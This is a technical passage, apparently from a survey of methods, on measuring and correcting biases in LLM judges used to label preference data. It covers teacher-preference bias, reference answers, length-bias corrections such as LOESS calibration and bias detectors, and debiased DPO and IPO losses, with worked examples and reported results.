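Most ordinary training data for judges has the opposite problem, because GPT-4 both wrote many of the answers and judged them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied what a fine-tuned judge learns from this. They trained two judges from the open model Mistral-7B on the same comparisons, one with verdicts and explanations from GPT-4 and the other with those from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tested both on the pairs from *OffsetBias*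 in which GPT-4 had written the worse answer.

The judge that learned from GPT-4 was right on only 18.2% of these pairs, compared with 26.9% for the one that learned from GPT-3.5 and 32.2% for Mistral before any judge training. On ordinary benchmarks with human labels, the judge that learned from GPT-4 was slightly more accurate than the one that learned from GPT-3.5, so choosing between them by standard accuracy would have meant picking the more biased judge.

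Liu and colleagues also repeated the comparison using only the examples on which both teachers gave the same verdict, so the two judges trained on identical labels and differed only in the explanations they learned to write. The judge taught by GPT-4 still did worse, at 18.0% compared with 23.0%. This means the judge learned part of the bias from the explanations, and filtering the labels would not remove that part. In the cases they examined, GPT-4's explanations praised informativeness, extensive citations and depth of reasoning, and the fine-tuned judge then favored vivid and knowledgeable answers that were off topic.

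Their correction, AGDe-Judge, brings in a cheaper assistant model that doesn't share the teacher's taste for its own answers. It works in three stages:

- The assistant labels the same pairs as the teacher. Liu and colleagues train a small model with DPO on pairs where the two agree, then use its implicit rewards to measure how far apart the answers are in every pair. They drop the pairs in which the teacher's preferred answer does not lead by a set margin.
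- The assistant lists the serious flaws in both answers and rewrites the teacher's explanation to take account of them.
- The judge trains on the remaining labels and the rewritten explanations.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the assistant, accuracy on the GPT-4 pairs rose from 18.2% to 39.1%. Filtering labels alone gave 27.4%, and rewriting explanations alone gave 33.5%. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points on MT-Bench and fell by 1.5 points on RewardBench, another standard test, so the correction did little harm elsewhere.

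The method is less convincing with the other assistant Liu and colleagues tried, the open model Qwen2.5-7B. AGDe-Judge reached 37.3%, but a judge trained only on Qwen's labels, without GPT-4 data, reached 36.0%, so most of the improvement there came from having a different teacher. The results also depend heavily on the margin, with 39.1% at a margin of 5 but only 27.7% at 0 and 23.9% at 10. Even the best judge chose GPT-4's deliberately bad answer in about 6 of 10 pairs, although these pairs are hard by design.

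An assistant can only reveal biases that it doesn't have. If GPT-4 and the assistant both favor longer answers, they will agree on many of the pairs where length decided the label, and the filter will treat those labels as reliable.

### What a reference answer gives a judge

A weak judge often makes mistakes because it can't work out the right answer, which leaves it little to judge by except length, format and tone. The developer can help by adding a reference answer (unrelated to the reference policy) to the judge's prompt, next to the two candidates. This is a good answer to the prompt the candidates respond to, so the judge no longer has to solve the problem itself to grade them.

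Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested reference answers with 11 open judges on five datasets of human preferences. GPT-4o wrote most of the references, and the judges saw each pair in both orders. On average, the judges agreed with the human label 73.7% of the time with the best prompt without references and 79.1% with the main reference prompt. Agreement between judges also rose, from 76.6% of comparisons to 81.4%.

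Weak judges gained the most. Mistral-7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6% and Llama-3-8B from 72.3% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen-2.5-14B lost about a point. GPT-4o gained less than one point from references it had written itself, which makes sense, since it could already produce the information in them.

The instructions for using the reference mattered as much as the reference itself. With an older prompt that gave little guidance on how to use the reference, replacing the judge's own answer with GPT-4o's raised accuracy only from 73.3% to 74.0%. The better prompt asks the judge to check facts against the reference, consider how closely each candidate matches it, and mark down content that goes beyond it. It also asks for brevity, so the improvement over older prompts can't all be attributed to the reference.

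### When the judge believes something else

A reference answer can correct a judge only if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested judges with references that contradicted what the judge had learned in training. They took questions with short factual answers from four datasets and replaced each correct reference with a false one. In a random swap, the replacement was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as a different person's name. In a plausible swap, it was a wrong answer written by GPT-5 that could pass as correct.

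Each question had one sentence that matched the original reference and one that matched the false reference. Thirteen judges graded both sentences against both references. The instructions defined a correct answer as one that agrees with the reference, so the judges only had to compare two short texts. A judge that followed the instructions would do equally well in all four combinations of sentence and reference.

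The largest drops came on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | Random swap: true reference | Random swap: false reference | Plausible swap: true reference | Plausible swap: false reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 84.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
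| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, and GPT-4o came close to doing this after random swaps, accepting only 14% of the sentences that matched the false reference. The drops were smaller on PopQA, which mostly asks about less familiar people. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, fell from 99.2% to 85.7%.

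Several results support the explanation that judges fall back on their own beliefs. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer, the gap almost disappeared, so the judges were able to follow the procedure. The gap was wider when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and wider for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which a model has less reason to be sure about.

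Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its gap on SciQ after random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step widened the gap to 66.2 points. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which such reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in every case the judge had relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference.

The references were false, so a judge that refuses to accept nonsense is behaving sensibly, and few developers would supply such references on purpose. But a judge also has to choose between the reference and its own belief when the reference is right and the belief is wrong, which is when a reference would be most valuable. The plausible swaps are the better guide to that situation. They caused much smaller losses, though GPT-4o still lost 22 points on SciQ. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, so a developer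 with a judge that strong has little reason to worry about this failure. Such a judge probably also gains less from references.

The gains Shi and colleagues measured are compatible with this. A reference helps when the judge doesn't already strongly favor an answer, so averages over many prompts can rise even if the reference fails on prompts where the judge is confidently wrong. The tasks also differed. Lee and colleagues tested only factual questions, while Shi and colleagues tested mostly open-ended ones.

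### A policy trained on reference-guided labels

Shi and colleagues then trained policies with these labels, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger open model, wrote a reference answer for each of 60,000 prompts. The smaller models first trained to imitate these references. Each then wrote five answers per prompt and served as its own judge, comparing all ten possible pairs with the reference in view. The answers with the best and worst average results became the chosen and rejected answers in a pair, and the model trained on these pairs with DPO.

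The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval and win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. A version of GPT-4 is the evaluator on both. ROUGE counts the words and two-word phrases that an answer shares with the reference, and ArmoRM is a reward model trained on preference data.

| Source of the DPO labels | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
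|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 53.9% | 42.2% | 48.8% | 56.5% |
| ROUGE | 56.4% | 52.1% | 50.9% | 67.4% |
| Own verdicts, no reference | 67.5% | 53.8% | 65.1% | 71.8% |
| Own verdicts with reference | 73.1% | 58.7% | 70.0% | 74.1% |
| ArmoRM | 73.9% | 58.6% | 66.8% | 72.2% |

Including reference answers in the judge's prompt added between 2.3 and 5.6 points. These gains are useful, but the smallest of the four is within the margin of error, and most of the improvement over imitation came from preference training. The policies improved most on coding and mathematics, where a judge benefits most from seeing a solution. Qwen's gain on creative tasks was smaller.

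Win rates show that the evaluator preferred the new policies, but not whether their answers also became longer, more heavily formatted or closer in style to DeepSeek-V3's. The ROUGE row gives some reason to suspect a shift towards DeepSeek-V3's style. ROUGE rewards only shared wording, not quality, yet it raised the Arena-Hard win rate by about 10 points for both models. Some of that gain must come from content, since an answer that shares the reference's words often shares its facts, but some could come from the evaluator preferring DeepSeek-V3's style.

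### What a reference costs and what it brings with it

References written by a model are cheap. DeepSeek-V3's 60,000 answers cost about $40, less than a tenth of a cent each, and a developer can reuse each one in every comparison for its prompt. Judging is a larger job, since ten comparisons per prompt came to 600,000 verdicts. Showing each pair in both orders would double that to 1.2 million, and including the reference makes the judge's input longer each time. References written or corrected by people cost far more, but they are the most likely to help a judge that is already as strong as the model that would otherwise write them. Shi and colleagues found consistent gains for leading judges when people had edited the references.

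When a judge looks for the candidate closest to a reference answer, the reference author's habits carry over into the labels, because the judge compares everything about the two texts, including length, headings and tone. One prompt that Shi and colleagues tried explicitly asks the judge to match both meaning and style. If the reference runs to 500 words with five headings, a candidate of similar shape will look closer to it than an equally good answer in one paragraph. For the 65-in-100 judge, such a reference would probably push the preference for length above 0.62, while a short one would push it down, perhaps below zero. The bias would then vary from prompt to prompt, depending on how each reference was written.

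Training directly on the references gives their style a second route into the policy. Shi and colleagues first train the model to imitate the references, so the reference policy has taken on some of DeepSeek-V3's style before the judge labels any pairs. The KL penalty then keeps the new policy close to that reference policy. When they repeated the experiment on Llama with references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the final AlpacaEval win rate fell from 73.1% to 44.4%, while the Arena-Hard rate hardly changed (58.7% to 58.3%). Quality alone can't easily explain a large drop on only one benchmark, and a difference in style is one possible explanation.

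Zhu and colleagues present the same property as an advantage. A developer can change what a judge prefers by changing the reference answers, without further training. This gives the developer some control over the judge's preference for length, but only if someone decides how long each reference should be instead of accepting whatever length a wordy model produces.

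## Length instructions, bias detectors and calibrated scores

Developers can correct for a judge's length bias without retraining it. The easiest way is to add a sentence to the judge's prompt telling it to ignore length. They can also have a second model review each verdict, or adjust the judge's scores afterwards.

### Telling the judge to ignore length

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested such an instruction on Llama-3.1-70B in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, using 500 grade-school math questions. For each question, the correct answer is just the final number, about 2 tokens long, and the wrong answer contains about 139 tokens of reasoning. The judge chose correctly 56.2% of the time with its usual prompt and 57.6% when the prompt included an instruction to avoid the bias. That is seven more correct verdicts in 500, which could easily be chance.

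The test is harsh, because a judge that can't solve the problem has some reason to trust a worked solution over a bare number. An instruction gives it no new information about which answer is right. Yang and colleagues argue that instructions help weaker models least, but they ran this comparison only with the 70B judge. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest judge in their study, had a much lower baseline, choosing the correct short answer only 20.2% of the time.

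More elaborate prompts don't reliably reduce length bias either. Soumik tried a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning and order swaps on his five judges, and no strategy reduced the bias in all of them. Step-by-step reasoning reduced format bias, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. The rubric asks for completeness and depth as well as accuracy, so it may favor longer answers. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer has superficial appeal, the rubric lowered Llama 3.3-70B's accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5%.

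Worked examples in the prompt may correct length bias better than instructions do. Schoch and Ji (2025) found in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* that models pick up a length bias from examples in the prompt, and that examples can also counter a length bias learned in fine-tuning. They studied language models' predictions in general, so a developer would still have to test this on a judge.

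Some judges need no correction, or need one in the other direction. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 11.3 percentage points more often than people did, and Llama-3.3-70B 9.9 points more often. Two small judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, chose it about 2 points less often than people. *Reliability without Validity* reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it audited and suggests that the problem has shrunk over two generations of models. It cautions against generalizing from its one rubric and one way of measuring length. GPT-4o-mini had the largest bias there too, but it was only 0.010, so the size of the bias probably depends heavily on the measure used.

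Any instruction also has to preserve the judge's ability to recognize a fuller answer. Soumik's judges all had this ability to begin with. When he cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, the judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases.

### Asking for answers of a set length

A developer can instead remove the length difference before judging by asking the model to write both answers to the same word count. The judge then can't favor an answer for being longer. Hu and colleagues used this approach for the length-matched references in their benchmark.

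Sampling both answers from one model has a weaker version of the same effect. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark built this way, correct answers average 562 tokens and incorrect ones 561. Individual pairs can still differ in length, but a judge that favors longer answers will favor correct and incorrect ones about equally. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) found in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* that about 80% of training pairs sampled from a single model differed by less than 600 characters, or roughly 100 words. On AlpacaEval, where the two answers come from different models, only about 40% did.

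If preference training uses a set length, someone has to choose it for each prompt, and the resulting labels contain no evidence about when a user would want a longer answer. If the length request stays in the training prompts, the policy practices on requests that users seldom make, but if the developer deletes it, the answers are no longer typical of what the policy would write without the request.

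### The Reasoning-based Bias Detector

Yang and colleagues propose a separate model that reviews the judge's verdicts, which they call the Reasoning-based Bias Detector. It covers verbosity, position, sentiment (a preference for a cheerful tone) and the bandwagon effect (a preference for whatever a stated majority favors). It does not cover formatting. A comparison goes through these steps:

- The judge gives its verdict.
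- The detector reads the question, the answers, the verdict, the judge's name and definitions of the four biases. It writes an analysis and ends with "Yes" or "No" for whether the verdict is biased.
- After a "No", the verdict stands. After a "Yes", the judge reads the analysis and decides again.
- The review repeats until the detector answers "No" or the process reaches a fixed number of rounds.

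To train the detector, Yang and colleagues made two versions of each question. For verbosity, the original showed the correct answer with its working, and the altered version kept only the answer's final number. They called a verdict biased if the judge was right on the original and wrong on the altered version. A teacher model then wrote an analysis of each verdict, and they kept only the analyses that reached the right conclusion about bias. They fine-tuned detectors with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on about 1,670 of these analyses.

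The table gives verbosity test results for four of the eight judges, using the 8-billion-parameter detector. The last column counts the questions each judge got right in both versions.

| Judge | Correct without detector | Correct with detector | Correct in both versions, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.6% | 91.2% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22.6% | 87.0% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.2% | 94.0% | 89.4% |
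| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.2% | 92.0% | 44.0% |

Averaged over all eight judges, accuracy rose by 37.2 points for verbosity, 9.9 for bandwagon and 8.5 for sentiment. For position, the share of questions that judges got right in both orders rose by 7.2 points.

Llama-3.1-8B's last two figures differ by 48 points. On nearly half of the questions, it was wrong when both answers showed their working but right when the correct answer was a bare number and the detector had commented. The judge seems to be following the detector rather than recovering its own verdict, which was wrong on these questions.

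The written analysis matters more than the warning. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.4% when it saw only the "Yes" or "No", and to 91.2% when it saw the full analysis. To check whether a detector could succeed by assuming that the short answer is right, Yang and colleagues also built a set in which the longer answer was always correct. A classifier trained only on "Yes" and "No" labels scored zero on it, while the detector trained on analyses still performed well.

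Gains on outside benchmarks were much smaller with the same 8-billion-parameter detector. In the verbosity tests, average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.1% on LLMBar and from 70.5% to 72.6% on JudgeBench, though Llama-3.1-405B fell from 80.7% to 74.1% on JudgeBench. The 14-billion-parameter detector raised the two averages to 79.2% and 77.3%, so a developer would probably need the larger one. Strong judges such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were among those that most often kept a verdict the detector had flagged.

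Each review takes about 1.5 seconds on one H100 GPU and costs about $0.0024 with GPT-4o as the judge. Reviewing the 600,000 verdicts in Shi and colleagues' training run would therefore take about 250 GPU-hours and cost about $1,400. It is unclear how well the method suits ordinary preference data, because most of the detector's training questions have a known better answer, whereas much of the harm from length bias occurs in pairs of equally good answers.

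### Calibrated probabilities and length trends

"Calibration" can refer to two different corrections. The usual one makes a judge's probabilities match outcomes, so that when it gives the first answer a 70% chance of winning, people prefer that answer 70% of the time. The other removes a trend from the judge's scores, such as a tendency to rise with answer length.

A judge can be calibrated in the first sense and still favor longer answers. Suppose it gives the first answer a 70% chance of being preferred in each of 200 pairs. In 100 of them the first answer is longer, and people prefer it 60% of the time. In the other 100 it is shorter, and people prefer it 80% of the time. People prefer the first answer 70% of the time overall, so the judge is calibrated on these pairs, but it overrates longer answers and underrates shorter ones by 10 points.

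Removing the trend doesn't ensure accurate probabilities either. If a judge's reward differences are all twice as large as they should be, subtracting the effect of length leaves the judge just as overconfident about everything else.

### Subtracting a curve of score against length

Huang and colleagues remove the trend from scores that a reward model has already given. They assume that each score r is the sum of a true reward r* and a bias b that depends only on the answer's length ℓ. The average score at a given length is then

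E[r | ℓ] = E[r* | ℓ] + b(ℓ)

If true quality is the same on average at every length, the first term on the right is a constant. The curve of average score against length therefore has the same shape as the bias, and the constant cancels when the developer compares two answers. Huang and colleagues also assume that the bias changes gradually with length and that there are enough answers at every length to estimate it.

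They estimate the curve with LOESS, or locally estimated scatterplot smoothing, which fits many small regressions instead of one line for the whole dataset:

- For each answer, take the third of the dataset that is closest to it in length.
- Give the nearest answers the most weight and fit a straight line through their scores. The line's value at the answer's own length is the expected score.
- Repeat the fit three times, giving less weight to answers whose scores are far from the curve, so that a few odd scores don't distort it.
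- Subtract the expected score from the actual one.
- For each prompt, mark the answer with the highest corrected score as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected, then train with DPO.

Here is an invented example with four answers to one prompt. The expected scores come from a curve fitted to thousands of other answers.

| Answer | Words | Score | Expected score at that length | Corrected score |
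|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| B | 200 | 1.4 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| C | 300 | 2.3 | 2.0 | +0.3 |
| D | 500 | 2.5 | 2.4 | +0.1 |

The original scores would make D the chosen answer and B the rejected one. After the correction, A is chosen and B is still rejected, so the policy learns from a chosen answer of 100 words instead of 500. The correction reverses three of the six comparisons among the four answers.

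The method needs no human labels or retraining of the reward model, and it processed 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. It also adapts to the judge, so if a reward model prefers short answers, its curve slopes down and the correction raises the scores of long ones. A fixed penalty per character can't do this. For a pairwise judge, Huang and colleagues convert its win probabilities to log-odds and fit them against the difference in length.

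They tested the labels by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B with DPO, using two reward models for each. The correction raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma. They also tried subtracting only part of the curve, with these results for Llama and one of the reward models:

| Share of the curve subtracted | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
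|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | 2,438 |
| 0.4 | 46.4% | 2,303 |
| 0.8 | 49.6% | 1,986 |
| 1.0 | 50.5% | 1,858 |

Llama's answers averaged 1,967 characters before preference training, so the full correction more than cancelled the growth in length. A plain penalty of 0.001 per character reached 48.4% in the same setting, so most of the gain did not depend on the LOESS curve. The win rate is also a lenient test, because it removes the effect of length from the evaluator's verdicts much as LOESS removes it from the labels. If both discard some real value of longer answers, the score won't reflect the loss.

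### When quality depends on length

The method's main weakness is that it always assumes quality is unrelated to length, as in the padding world. In the example, the expected score rises by 1.4 between 100 and 500 words. Suppose 0.5 of that rise is real because longer answers tend to contain something useful, and only 0.9 is bias. Subtracting 0.9 from D's score leaves 1.6, just above A's 1.5, so D should have won. Subtracting the full 1.4 also removes the real part and reverses a correct label.

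Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for some sets of prompts, such as one where every prompt asks for the most concise answer. They suggest adjusting how much of the curve to subtract, which requires the developer to already know how quality relates to length.

On RewardBench, a benchmark with known correct choices, their correction raised the average score of 33 reward models by about 3 points, and no model lost more than about 1 point. But always picking the shorter answer gets 60% of RewardBench right, so any shift towards brevity tends to help there. Scores were highest when the correction subtracted 1.4 times the estimated trend. A developer who tuned the correction on this benchmark would therefore train a judge to prefer short answers.

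Fitting one curve to answers from many prompts can also mix up differences between prompts with differences between answers. Reward models trained on comparisons can score all answers to one prompt higher than all answers to another without affecting any label. If essay prompts get low scores, the curve will dip at long lengths, and subtracting it will favor longer answers within each prompt. Lamparth and colleagues note a related problem with linear estimates of how reward depends on length. Giving all answers to a prompt the same bonus changes these estimates but not the optimal policy.

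The method can also correct for other countable features. Correcting for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases raised the RewardBench average by 1.86 points. Correcting for formatting and length together raised it by 2.58 points, less than the 2.93 from correcting for length alone. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because the two features are correlated. Other developers build a nonlinear length term into the reward model during its training.

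### Why a calibration can fail on newly selected pairs

A correction that works on one set of pairs may fail on another, even with the same judge. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for active preference learning, in which the developer pays for labels only on the pairs that seem most informative.

For a pair Z, let δ(Z) be the judge's probability of preferring the first answer minus the human probability. Let X(Z) be the difference between the two answers in the features that determine reward, such as length. The average of δ · X over a set of pairs measures how far the judge's errors line up with those features. If it is zero, the errors balance out. Otherwise, treating the judge's labels as human ones can pull the fitted reward away from human preferences. Write b_old for this average on the pairs used for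 calibration and b_new for its value on the selected pairs. Then

b_new = b_old + E_old[(ω(Z) − 1) · δ(Z) · X(Z)]

Here ω(Z) is how much more often a pair appears in the new set than in the old one. The second term is the residual bias that selection exposes.

Suppose half the calibration pairs are about coding and half are casual chat. The first answer is always one unit longer, so X = 1, and the judge always gives it a 70% chance of being preferred. People prefer it 60% of the time in coding and 80% in chat. The judge's errors are +0.10 and −0.10, so b_old is zero and the judge is perfectly calibrated on this mix. If the selection method then draws 80% of its pairs from coding, b_new is 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06, because people now prefer the longer answer 64% of the time and the judge still gives it 70%. A length correction fitted to human labels on the original mix would be zero,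 so it would not reduce this error.

In the earlier example with 200 pairs, the average is 0.10 before any selection, even though the judge is calibrated. Training a policy also changes the distribution, and Lamparth and colleagues warn that corrections such as LOESS can look sound on old answers but fail on the optimized policy's answers.

### Selecting pairs with the judge's bias in mind

Du and colleagues respond by changing which pairs the judge labels. Their method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design, models the human log-odds as X · θ and the judge's as X · θ + W · a. The vector θ describes what people value, W describes the features on which the judge differs from people, and a is the size of those differences. In statistics, a is called a nuisance parameter because it has to be estimated even though it isn't the quantity of interest.

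Some pairs look informative about human preferences but could equally well be showing the judge's bias. The method counts only the information about θ that remains after allowing for this:

I_eff = A − C · D⁻¹ · Cᵀ

A is the apparent information about human preferences, D is the information about the judge's departures, and C is the overlap between them. With one feature of each kind, and A = 10, D = 10 and C = 8, only 10 − 64/10 = 3.6 units of information about human preferences remain. If people and the judge's bias respond to length in exactly the same way, judge labels alone leave no such information, which is the ambiguity that Ferrara and colleagues proved. The method then selects the pairs that minimize the expected error in θ, giving more weight to errors that would change the policy most.

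Du and colleagues tested this with 17 judges on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They used 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels, and repeated each of the 15 combinations of label counts on 15 random splits. They measured proxy regret, which is how much worse the policy implied by the fitted reward is than one based on a larger set of human preferences.

| How pairs were selected | Proxy regret (× 1,000) | Accuracy on human choices |
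|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| By information, ignoring the judge's bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| By information, adjusted for the judge's bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Adjusting for the bias lowered proxy regret by 29.1% compared with an otherwise identical design that ignores it, but accuracy on human choices hardly changed. The policies in this comparison are calculated from the fitted rewards over fixed sets of answers, so the result doesn't show that a language model trained on the selected labels would improve by a similar amount.

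The label budgets leave out the 8,575 comparisons, labeled by both people and the judge, from which the method first learned how each judge departs from human labels. In a simulation with 960 new judge labels and 960 new human ones, the design that ignored the bias did better than the adjusted one when earlier comparisons were scarce. The two designs were about equal when there were as many earlier comparisons as new judge labels, and the adjusted design did better once there were twice as many.

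## Correcting AI labels with a small set of human labels

Du and colleagues use human labels to decide which pairs a judge should label. Xia and colleagues instead correct the training loss. They train on many AI labels, use a small number of human-labeled pairs to measure how far the AI labels distort the loss, and subtract that distortion.

The idea comes from prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many automated predictions with a few trusted measurements. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer answer. The judge labels 100,000 pairs, and people label a random 500 of them. The developer takes the judge's rate over all the pairs and subtracts the average difference between the judge's labels and the people's labels on the 500. The result is correct on average however bad the judge is, because the subtraction cancels the judge's average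 error.

### The debiased DPO loss

Debiased DPO, or DDPO, applies this to the loss:

L_DDPO = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(i, AI label) − (1/n) Σⱼ wⱼ · [ℓ(j, AI label) − ℓ(j, human label)]

The first sum runs over N pairs with AI labels, and the second over n pairs with both AI and human labels. ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss for one pair with the given label. The weight wⱼ is 1 if the same model wrote the answers in both sets.

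When the judge and the person agree on a pair, the two losses in the bracket are equal and the pair adds nothing to the correction. When they disagree, let m be the implicit reward of the judge's choice minus that of the person's choice. The bracket is −log σ(m) + log σ(−m), which simplifies to −m. Subtracting it adds m/n to the loss, so training lowers the implicit reward of the judge's choice relative to that of the person's.

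Suppose people label 500 pairs of equally good answers. They pick the longer answer in 50% of the pairs and the 65-in-100 judge picks it in 65%, so the estimated error is 0.15. Let m be the implicit reward of the longer answer minus that of the shorter one. The AI labels push m in proportion to 0.65 − σ(m), and the correction subtracts 0.15, leaving 0.50 − σ(m). This is zero at m = 0, so training no longer favours either length. In the detail world, people would also pick the longer answer in 65% of the pairs, so the estimated error would be zero and the loss would not change. The human labels therefore show how large the bias is, which can't be determined from the judge's labels alone.

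### A change to the labels or to the loss

This method is both a label-time and a training-time correction. Its evidence comes from labels on which a judge and a person disagreed, but it makes the correction in the loss and leaves the AI labels unchanged.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, use almost the same loss to train image generators, and they show that it is equivalent to ordinary DPO with altered labels. Write 1 if the first answer wins and 0 if the second does. Pairs that only the judge labeled keep their AI label. A pair that a person also labeled gets the target

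AI label + (all pairs / human-labeled pairs) · (human label − AI label)

If people label 1,250 of 5,000 pairs, the multiplier is 5,000 / 1,250 = 4. When the judge chose the first answer (1) and the person chose the second (0), the target is 1 + 4 · (0 − 1) = −3. The multiplier makes up for the three-quarters of pairs that no person checked.

With a target of −3, the loss keeps falling without limit as the policy moves towards the person's choice, whereas the ordinary DPO loss flattens out once the policy ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin. A network can therefore keep lowering its loss by memorizing individual pairs, without learning anything general about the judge's errors, so it matters that developers limit the number of training steps.

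The judge must also not have been trained on the human labels that the developer uses to correct it. Pham and colleagues point out that the judge would otherwise match those labels too well, and the correction would shrink towards zero. A developer who fine-tunes a judge therefore has to keep some human labels out of the training data.

### How many human labels the correction needs

If the human and AI labels are independent within the equally good pairs, the standard error of the estimated 0.15 is √((0.65 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.50)/n). If the estimate is one standard error too low, the policy's odds of giving the longer answer are multiplied by the factor in the last column below, at the exact optimum with β = 0.1.

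| Human-labeled pairs | Standard error | Remaining factor |
|---|---|---|
| None (no correction) | – | about 490 |
| 50 | 0.098 | about 50 |
| 500 | 0.031 | about 3.5 |

An estimate that is too high by the same amount favors short answers by the same factor, so correcting with fifty labels can leave a strong preference for either short or long answers.

Rare biases are much harder to correct. Suppose the judge also favors answers with invented citations by 0.15, and such an answer appears in 2% of pairs. A random sample of 500 contains about 10 of these pairs, so the standard error is 0.22, which is larger than the bias. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 takes about 25,000 human labels. The bias averages only 0.003 over the whole dataset, but a model can still learn it in training, as happened with Zhang and colleagues' rare list pairs. The developer could ask people to label more of the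 pairs with citations and then give those pairs less weight, but would first have to suspect that citations were a problem.

### Human labels on another model's answers

Human labels often come from an older public dataset, in which a different model wrote the answers. Its judge errors may not be typical of the new answers. If the older model was terse, for example, the dataset contains few of the long answers on which a length bias has most effect. Xia and colleagues adjust for this with a density ratio:

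w = [π_AI(y₁ | x)/π_human(y₁ | x)] · [π_AI(y₂ | x)/π_human(y₂ | x)]

Here π_AI is the model that generated the answers in the AI-labeled set, and π_human is the model that generated those in the human-labeled set. A pair that π_AI is six times as likely as π_human to generate counts six times as much.

These ratios can become extreme because an answer's probability is a product over all its tokens. If π_AI gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability 5% higher than π_human does, the ratio is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. One such pair could outweigh all the other human labels. Xia and colleagues prove an error bound that assumes the ratios stay within fixed limits and that grows with any error in estimating them. The weights also depend only on how likely each answer is given its prompt, so they don't correct for a different mix of prompts in the human-labeled set.

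The easiest solution is to draw the human-labeled pairs at random from the AI-labeled ones, which makes every weight 1. Xia and colleagues did this in their main DDPO tests, so we can learn little from those results about how the weights behave. Pham and colleagues also usually sample at random, and found little gain from giving pairs different weights.

### The IPO version

DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which works poorly when people almost always choose the same answer. The implied reward difference is then so large that the KL penalty hardly restrains the policy. Identity preference optimization, or IPO, instead maximizes the probability that the policy's answer beats the reference policy's, minus β times the KL divergence. The debiased version, DIPO, repeats these steps during training:

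- The policy writes one answer to each prompt and the reference policy writes two.
- The judge compares the policy's answer with each of the other two, which gives an estimate of the policy's win rate.
- On the human-labeled pairs, the developer averages the AI label minus the human label. Pairs that the current policy and the reference policy would be likely to write get more weight.
- The developer subtracts this average from the estimated win rate and updates the policy.

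For the 65-in-100 judge, the correction lowers the long answer's win rate over an equally good short one from 0.65 to 0.50. Even without the correction, the bias affects IPO less than DPO at the same β. If half the reference policy's answers are long, the judge gives long answers an average win rate of 0.575 and short ones 0.425. IPO's exact solution multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.15/β), which is about 4.5 at β = 0.1, compared with 490 for DPO. Developers may choose a smaller β for IPO, though, because win rates can differ by at most 1.

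DIPO's estimate tolerates some error in the judge and in the weights because its lasting error depends on the product of those two errors. But the weights change with the policy, and the more the policy changes, the fewer human-labeled pairs resemble its answers. Xia and colleagues cap the weights to keep training stable, but their theory assumes the caps never take effect. If they do, some bias returns.

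### Results on text

Xia and colleagues tested DDPO on three tasks. A 125-million-parameter model continued film reviews in a positive tone, and Qwen2.5-1.5B summarized forum posts and answered single questions. People supplied the correct labels for the summaries and answers, and GPT-4o-mini supplied them for the reviews. To imitate a bad judge, they flipped 40% of the labels at random, then restored the correct label for 20% of the pairs. They compared DDPO with ordinary DPO on the mixed labels and on fully correct ones.

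In a fourth test, the small model Qwen3-1.7B was the judge, and the larger Qwen3-30B took the place of people and evaluated the results. For summaries and dialogue, the table shows win rates at the lower of the two sampling temperatures, which makes the model's output vary less.

| Task | Mixed labels | DDPO | All correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
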